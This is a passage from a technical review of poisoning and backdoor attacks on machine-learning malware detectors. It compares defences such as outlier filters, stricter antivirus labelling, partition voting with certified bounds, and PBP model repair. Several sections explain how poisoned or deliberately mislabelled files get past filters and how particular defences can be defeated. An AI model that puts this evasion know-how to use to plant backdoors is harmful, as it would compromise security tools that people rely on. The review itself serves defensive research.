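(The averages above follow from the paper's results for the eight detectors. Its own averages for the defences differ from these by up to two points, for no obvious reason.)

The loss filter achieved the best result, on IMCFN, but this depended on the label source. With Microsoft Defender's labels, the filter reduced the attack's success on that model only from 100% to 88%. SCAn was also less effective on MalGraph with those labels, reducing success from 98% to 85%. Partitioned training did somewhat better with Defender's labels, cutting success from 98% to 77% on MalGraph and from 98% to 80% on OpcodeTransformer. In a few cases a defence increased the attack's success. For example, partitioned training raised it from 87% to 95% on MalConv2 with 13-engine labels.

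Each class contained about 84,000 clean training files and 3,000 poisoned ones. Removing 5% of a class meant removing more than 4,000 files, enough to include all the poisoned ones, so the filters must have ranked many clean files as more suspicious than poisoned ones. We would expect this if the altered copies look like ordinary programs and lie close to other copies with the same wrong label, as in the TikTok attack.

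Removing most of the poison wouldn't have been enough either. If a filter had found 90 of the 100 copies of each target, ten would have remained, and about that many gave the attacker a 70% success rate without a filter. Partitioned training doesn't lower the poison rate, because each of the five models gets about 20 copies of each target in a training set a fifth of the size. At least three models would have to resist the poison to outvote it.

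### What each attacker knows

The two 2026 attackers differ mainly in whether they know about the detector or about the labels.

| | *Gray-Box Poisoning* | *Weaponizing Ground Truth* |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's features | Known | Unknown |
| Training data | Similar public data | Unknown |
| Detector | Imitated with a proxy | Unknown |
| Source of labels | No access | Can submit files and see verdicts |
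| Filter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Goal | Make the detector miss more malware in general | Get chosen files misclassified |
| Main assumption | The pipeline mislabels the poison | The developer collects the poison |

In Li and colleagues' five-number scheme, the *Gray-Box* attacker is roughly (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and Bi-Iocane's is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a black-box attacker. None of the six defences came close to stopping Bi-Iocane's attacker, although sanitising is supposed to work against both. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that sanitising works against black-box attackers.

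Bi-Iocane's attacker is arguably not ignorant, since repeatedly scanning files reveals a great deal about how the defender will label them, but the scheme has no entry for the label source. Such access isn't unusual. *Trident* cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their files to services such as VirusTotal and modify them until no engine detects them.

The assumption that the developer collects the poisoned files is harder to assess. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* puts these files directly into the training data, but a company that takes samples mainly from its own customers might never collect them. The paper's success rates therefore apply only once the files are in the developer's collection.

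### How a filter inherits wrong labels

Many filters depend on most labels being right and the wrong ones being scattered, as random label flips would be. But antivirus errors cluster, because an engine that mislabels one file with a misleading byte pattern will probably mislabel every file with that pattern.

Using more engines helps less than it seems to, because verdicts from closely related products are not independent. Attempts to turn malicious labels benign succeeded 99.12% of the time against each of Avast and AVG, which belong to the same company.

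The errors can also get into a filter's reference data. If a developer uses antivirus verdicts to choose "verified" benign files, the filter may judge new files against mislabelled ones. A filter such as RONI, which measures how a training sample affects accuracy on validation files, would count a correct prediction as a mistake if the validation label were wrong.

Using the detector itself to label new files, instead of antivirus engines, doesn't solve the problem. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a method that updates a malware detector on its own predicted labels. Attackers can't poison this training through antivirus verdicts, but the detector may learn from its own mistakes, and the paper calls targeted poisoning an open challenge.

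### Checking labels and sources

The easiest check is a stricter labelling rule. *Maat* (2020) points out that there is no standard rule and that researchers have mostly relied on intuition. *MH-1M* (2025) recommends labelling an Android app malicious if at least four engines flag it. A typical altered app from Lan's experiment, with 13 detections, would still be labelled malicious under that rule. The altered benign Windows programs, with an average of 26 detections, would be labelled malicious even with a threshold of ten.

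EMBER's rule would do much better, because it leaves any file with between 1 and 40 detections unlabelled. The average detection counts for Lan's apps and both kinds of altered Windows file fall in that range, so most of these files would probably never have entered the labelled training data. This evidence is indirect, because nobody tried to get past EMBER's rule in these tests, and an attacker could combine more byte patterns to raise the count. The rule also leaves new malware unlabelled when only a few engines recognise it, and this is the malware a detector most needs to learn about.

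Rescanning files later could help with both problems, because engines add signatures for new malware and correct some false alarms. But a fixed threshold doesn't stay suitable. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that VirusTotal regularly adds and removes engines, including ones that label apps correctly. The researchers advise rescanning and choosing a new threshold each time. They studied ordinary errors, so we don't know how long a deliberately mislabelled file would keep its label.

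*Weaponizing Ground Truth* also recommends finding groups of very similar files and limiting their number or weight in training. This addresses the attack more directly, since Bi-Iocane depends on adding many copies of the same file. The limit would have to be very low, though, because five copies per target still gave a 56% success rate with 13-engine labels. The paper doesn't test such a limit. *Gray-Box* removed near-duplicates when building its dataset, which shows that the step is practical, but it did so before the attack.

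A developer could also look for nearly identical files with different labels, as Lan and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this idea either. If the collection contains the real TikTok labelled benign and 100 near-copies labelled malicious, the developer has good reason to examine the whole group.

Android apps carry their developer's digital signature, which becomes invalid when someone else modifies the app. Lan and colleagues propose lists of trusted signatures for well-known apps. Such a list would show that an altered TikTok didn't come from TikTok's developer, but not that the malicious label was wrong, because criminals also distribute modified copies of popular apps with real malware inside. The list would be more useful after training, to stop the detector from blocking the genuine app.

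*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes cryptographic records for the data, software and models in a machine learning system. Developers can use these records to detect changes made to a file or label after it was recorded, but not to detect a label that was already wrong when it arrived, so a Bi-Iocane file would get a valid record. Knowing where each file came from would still help developers clean up, since after identifying one poisoned file they could remove everything else from the same source.

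The most reliable check is probably to get a label from something other than antivirus engines. A sandbox should show that an altered benign program does nothing malicious. It may help less with altered malware, because Bi-Iocane's attacker doesn't need the poisoned copies to run. If the changes have broken the program, it may show no malicious behaviour in the sandbox, which would appear to confirm the benign label.

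Human analysts can correct many of these labels but can examine only a few files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a drift detector picks out the new files that least resemble the training data. Analysts examine these files (500 in most of the tests), and the developer adds the most unusual ones to the training set. The researchers assumed every label was correct, which limits the attacker to clean-label backdoors.

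On Windows, those backdoors achieved nothing that ordinary evasion hadn't. After 100 poisoned benign files had entered the training set, the classifier classified between 87% and 100% of malware with the trigger as benign, but the same changes fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 96% and 100% of the time. On Android, with changes limited to 50 features, 4,000 poisoned apps did raise the success rate, from about 72% to 87%.

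To succeed in practice, the attacker's malware also has to stay out of the group of files that analysts examine. Adding more poison sometimes lowered the overall success rate because it made the malware more likely to reach an analyst. Some of the drift detectors use a neural network that compresses each file and then reconstructs it. In learning to distinguish many poisoned files, the network moved files with the trigger away from typical benign ones, which made the attacker's malware look more unusual.

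This kind of pipeline also conflicts with the standard filters. It adds the most unusual files to the training set because the detector learns the most from them, while an outlier filter removes unusual files because they may be poison. A developer who used both could discard many of the files that analysts had just labelled by hand.

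## Can any defence hold against an attacker who knows the whole pipeline?

Each of the filters described so far stops some attacks and misses others. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can stop them all unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, because without such assumptions a backdoor looks the same as a naturally occurring pattern.

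### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Their examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained classifier then tended to label any picture as a cat once they added a hat. Hats appear in ordinary photographs, so a filter has no obvious basis for removing a picture of a cat wearing one. They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

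Suppose 30 benign programs in a training set share an odd combination of header values. An attacker may have planted them, or a small company may have built all its products with the same unusual tool. If the files and labels are identical in both cases, a filter that examines nothing else has to treat them the same way. It will therefore either keep the poison when there is an attack or delete the company's products when there isn't.

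This doesn't make every backdoor undetectable. The isolation forest found every file with a rare-value trigger, after all. But it does mean that every filter relies on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences in this way:

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples form separate groups inside a neural network | Spectral signatures | The attacker designs poison that doesn't form a separate group |
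| The trigger has a certain shape or size | Searches for small triggers | The attacker uses a large but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Training on poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Inverse self-paced learning | The attacker plants suitable files with correct labels |
| The classifier needs only patterns that are more common than the poison | Votes among models trained on separate data | Many useful patterns are rare |

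### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attack's success. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on samples with that feature when exactly $k$ of its training samples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

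A picture of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot about that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature, because the model learns very little from one more picture with grass in it. The researchers assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of samples. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and that a defence would then have no reason to pick out the attacker's trigger instead.

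To measure strength, they trained 100,000 neural networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other one. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support each other and removed the 10% of images that turned up most often in such groups. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, an exact search would provably find the poisoned images and no others. Exact search is NP-hard, so they used an approximation.

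The tests covered eight attacks, with poison rates between 1.5% and 10%. Before filtering, the classifier correctly labelled between 11% and 76% of pictures carrying the trigger. Afterwards, it labelled 83% to 85% of them correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on pictures carrying the trigger was 31% or lower for three of the attacks. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the new filter on six attacks, but reached only 71% on one of the others. The new assumption therefore gave more consistent protection, at least on CIFAR-10.

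One of the eight attacks also exposed a weakness in the defence. At 5% poison, the backdoor worked so well with half of the planted images that adding more made no difference, so its measured strength was about zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time instead of 50%. A defender who didn't know which images were poisoned would have to try several subset sizes, and an attacker who knew the size could add enough poison to cause the same problem again.

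### Malware families are strong features too

In a clean malware training set, the strongest feature may well be a malware family. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of repairing classifiers on an Android dataset of 400 families, which have between 1 and 2,897 samples each and an average of 37. Members of a family often share code, and Drebin became much better at detecting a new family with only ten samples of it. A filter that removes the small group with the strongest feature could therefore start with the samples that a detector most needs. Removing a tenth of EMBER would also discard 60,000 files.

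The assumption has another problem on EMBER. It requires a trigger that fails on an unpoisoned model, so that the planted files account for the trigger's success. Nguyen and colleagues found that a clean neural network already missed almost 90% of malware with the blended trigger. Planting files can't add much to that, so the trigger's measured strength would be low and the filter might overlook the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues would reasonably call such a model compromised from the start, but the developer still has to deal with the vulnerability.

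Developers of malware classifiers have information that the feature vectors leave out, such as who submitted a file and what it does in a sandbox. They could use this to distinguish the attacker's 30 programs from the small company's, but doing so also requires assumptions, such as that the attacker can't submit files through many unrelated accounts.

### A limit on the average damage

A defender who can't find all the poison can still try to limit the damage from what remains. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on this damage for filters like the sphere and the slab. They assumed the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, so the limit doesn't depend on keeping either secret.

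Let $D$ contain $n$ clean samples, let the attacker add $\varepsilon n$ more, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the filter's feasible set. For any model $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the loss the poison would add if every planted sample were the one that $\theta$ fits worst. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so whatever the attacker plants, the defender's model can't have a higher total than $U(\theta)$. Losses are never negative, so its average loss on the clean data can't exceed $U(\theta)$. The defender looks for the $\theta$ that makes $U(\theta)$ lowest.

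Suppose some model has an average hinge loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on anything the filter lets through. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier would misclassify at most 9% of the clean samples.

This works only if the clean training data resembles future data and the filter keeps the clean samples that matter. Training must also find the model with the lowest loss, which rules out neural networks because an attacker might steer them towards a worse solution. Finally, the attacker must not be able to alter the filter.

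When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the filter from the true class centroids, they could guarantee an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish, with 30% poison. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. When they computed the centroids from the poisoned data instead, as a real defender would have to, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 22%.

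On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the ideal filter. The researchers attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker more options inside the feasible set. Drebin's 545,000 strings would probably give an attacker the same advantage.

The limit is also poorly suited to backdoors because it applies to the average over ordinary files. A classifier that accepts every sample of one attacker's malware and handles everything else correctly would easily satisfy it. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing designs, because calculating the limit requires clean data that a deployed system wouldn't have.

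### Votes from models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, guarantee individual verdicts instead of an average. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training sample into a number, which alone decides which of $k$ parts the sample joins.
2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. All $k$ models vote on a new file, and the class with the most votes wins.

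A planted file enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. For this to hold, the hash must depend only on the file itself. If it depended on the file's position in a list, one planted file could shift all the later ones into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds.

With $n_1$ votes for the winning class and $n_2$ for the other, the verdict is safe against

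$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

planted files, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the losing class and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote on a file, 170 for malicious and 80 for benign. At worst, each planted file turns one malicious vote into a benign one, so 45 planted files can tie the vote at 125 each. If the defender treats ties as malicious, the verdict stays malicious with up to 45 planted files, or up to 44 if ties count as benign. In EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, 45 is a poison rate of 0.0075%.

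The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the hash function, the learning algorithm and every model. It also covers deleted samples. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one sample and inserting another.

### How much poison the vote can tolerate

Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models is guaranteed safe against at most $k/2$ planted files. With five models, the guarantee covers no more than two files, which explains why partitioned training did so little against Bi-Iocane's 100 copies per target.

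Using more models lets the defence tolerate more poison, but leaves fewer files to train each one. To guarantee a verdict against a poison rate of $p$ in a set of $n$ files, the defender needs at least $2pn$ models, so each gets at most $1/(2p)$ files. At 1% poison, that limit is 50 files per model, and collecting more data doesn't raise it.

The table applies this to attacks on malware detectors. In one of them, from *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, adding mislabelled adversarial malware as 0.5% of the training data raised the share of such malware that evaded the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%.

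| Attack | Planted files | Models needed, at least | Files per model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of TikTok | 5 of 33,000 | 10 | 3,300 |
| SBV backdoor, scaled to EMBER | 30 of 600,000 | 60 | 10,000 |
| StingRay, average successful attack | 77 of 85,000 | 154 | 550 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 100 of 100,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Explanation-guided backdoor, lowest rate | 1,500 of 600,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
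| Mislabelled adversarial malware, scaled to EMBER | 3,000 of 600,000 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Explanation-guided backdoor at 1% | 6,000 of 600,000 | 12,000 | 50 |

A guarantee against 45 files covers only the first two rows. Covering the last three would require training models on so few files that the models would probably be poor detectors.

How well voting works with such small models depends on the task. On 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each. The vote was right 93% of the time, and half of the test digits kept their correct label when up to 509 training images were inserted or deleted. On CIFAR-10, 50 models with 1,000 images each were right only 70% of the time, and half of the test pictures kept their correct label against up to nine such changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of changes fell to five.

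The figures are much better against an attacker who can only flip labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 models was right 89% of the time, and its predictions for half of the images withstood 392 flipped labels. However, the unlabelled data must be trustworthy, which is hard to guarantee when malware authors supply some of the files.

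*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by assigning each sample to several models according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean samples to get a prediction right, then a training set of $n$ samples can tolerate only on the order of $n/m$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

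The guarantee also creates a problem for malware detection, because it keeps honest files as well as planted ones from changing a verdict. Suppose a new malware family appears, and the existing models classify it as benign by 170 votes to 80. The developer collects 40 samples, labels them correctly and retrains, but the verdict provably stays benign. The average family in Nguyen and colleagues' Android dataset has fewer than 40 samples, so this case would not be unusual. An analyst can still detect the new family by using a signature instead of the classifier.

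### What the guarantee means for a backdoor

Partition voting guarantees that poison won't change a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong even without poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the method covers backdoors on the assumption that the trigger doesn't work without poisoning. On EMBER, where the blended trigger fooled a clean network almost 90% of the time, many guaranteed verdicts on triggered malware would probably be "benign".

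*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) addresses this by combining partition voting with a guarantee against evasion. It trains neural networks on separate parts of the data, then uses existing methods to check whether a trigger of limited size could change each network's classification. Suppose 170 of 250 networks classify a file as malicious, and the check shows that no such trigger could change 150 of those classifications. Even if the other 100 networks all counted as votes for benign, the malicious verdict would hold against any trigger up to that size combined with 25 planted files, provided ties count as malicious. Adding protection against triggers therefore reduces how much poison the vote can tolerate.

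PECAN is one of the few certified defences that researchers have evaluated on malware as well as images. *BagFlip*, by the same team of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, presents another, which also covers attackers who change both the training data and the file they want accepted. *DRSM* offers a guarantee for a malware detector that reads raw bytes, but only against evasion. It limits the effect of a continuous block of altered bytes on a trained model and doesn't protect the training data.

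Guaranteed backdoor detection might cover some attacks that are too large for voting. *CBD* (2023) introduces a detector that inspects a finished model and is guaranteed to find certain backdoors. It works best on strong triggers that the model has learned robustly, whereas guaranteed training methods work best against weak attacks with little poison. The paper expresses the hope that all future attacks will be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to defeat, but nothing yet rules out attacks in between.

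### Secrets and random choices

Li and colleagues advise defenders to keep their feature set secret, and hidden features did badly weaken StingRay's attack on Drebin.

Steinhardt and colleagues object in general to relying on secrecy. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, and they point out that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer a system. A malware detector that runs on customers' computers is an easy target, because the attacker can buy a copy and take the feature extractor apart. If the detector runs on the company's servers, the attacker can change one property of a file at a time and see whether the verdict changes. That takes many queries, so limiting them helps. If the feature set does leak, replacing it means rebuilding the extractor and reprocessing the whole collection.

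Kerckhoffs allowed for a secret key, which is easy to replace. Partition voting could use such a key in its hash function, so that an attacker couldn't tell which part of the training data a planted file would join. The guarantee would stay the same, since it already assumes the worst case, but real attacks would need more planted files. Suppose it takes ten planted files to turn one of the 250 models in the earlier example. An attacker who knows the hash can aim ten files at each of 46 models and overturn the verdict with 460. With a secret key, the files would spread out at random, and it would take about 1,800 before 46 models received at least ten each.

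The same trick does little for standard filters, since Koh and colleagues designed one set of poison to pass all five.

Random choices made after the poison arrives are safer than a lasting secret, because they can't leak beforehand. In bagging, for instance, the defender trains each model on a random sample of the data and has the models vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that this keeps a verdict unchanged up to some number of altered, deleted or inserted training samples. Levine and Feizi note that the guarantee is probabilistic and that, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the typical image tolerates less poison under bagging than under their own method.

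### Repairing a trained model

A defender can try to remove the backdoor from the trained classifier instead of cleaning the training data. PBP (post-training backdoor purification), a method by Nguyen and colleagues, does this for neural networks using a small set of clean files. It doesn't apply to the decision trees of the EMBER baseline.

The defender first trains a new network on the clean files, penalising it for differences from the suspect network in the average and variance of each layer's activity. This is meant to make the new network imitate the suspect one's internal behaviour, including the backdoor. The parts that need the largest adjustments during this training probably carry the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it further on the clean files, regularly reversing the updates for those parts to move them away from what they had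 learned.

The main tests used a tenth of the training data as clean files and poison rates from 0.5% to 5%.

| | EMBER, blended trigger | Android, Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 99% | 83–100% |
| After ordinary further training on clean files | 99.5–99.9% | 82–100% |
| After PBP | 15–18% | 1–13% |
| Attack success on a model without poison | Almost 90% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on ordinary files, before → after PBP | 99.0% → 96.5% | 98.6% → 96.8% |

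PBP seems to have repaired the Android model, since the trigger had no effect on a clean model and little effect after PBP. It substantially weakened the backdoor even with only about 1,000 clean apps, 1% of the training data.

The EMBER result is harder to interpret. Removing the backdoor perfectly would have lowered the attack's success rate only to almost 90%, so most of PBP's improvement must come from making the network harder to evade. That is useful, but the attack's high success rate even without a backdoor also explains why ordinary further training appeared to fail so completely.

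Nguyen and colleagues say that the repaired networks lose accuracy because they flag more benign files. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so a 2.5-point drop in accuracy would mean about five extra false alarms per 100 benign files, far too many for an antivirus product. On the Android data, 20 more rounds of training on the clean apps recovered part of the loss. Accuracy rose to between 97.5% and 98.2%, and the attack success rate was 8% or less.

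PBP is meant partly for companies that get a classifier from an untrusted supplier, who could do worse than poison the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like one trained honestly, yet misclassifies almost any input after a small change that only someone with a secret key can compute. An attacker who only contributes files has less control over the model.

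Both attacks in the PBP experiments predate the defence, so neither was designed to survive it. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably find it easiest to target the clean files used for the repair. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can be sure these files are clean, suggest public malware archives as one source, and leave the effect of poisoned files among them to future work. A defender who collects the repair set from the same sources as the training set would have to filter both.
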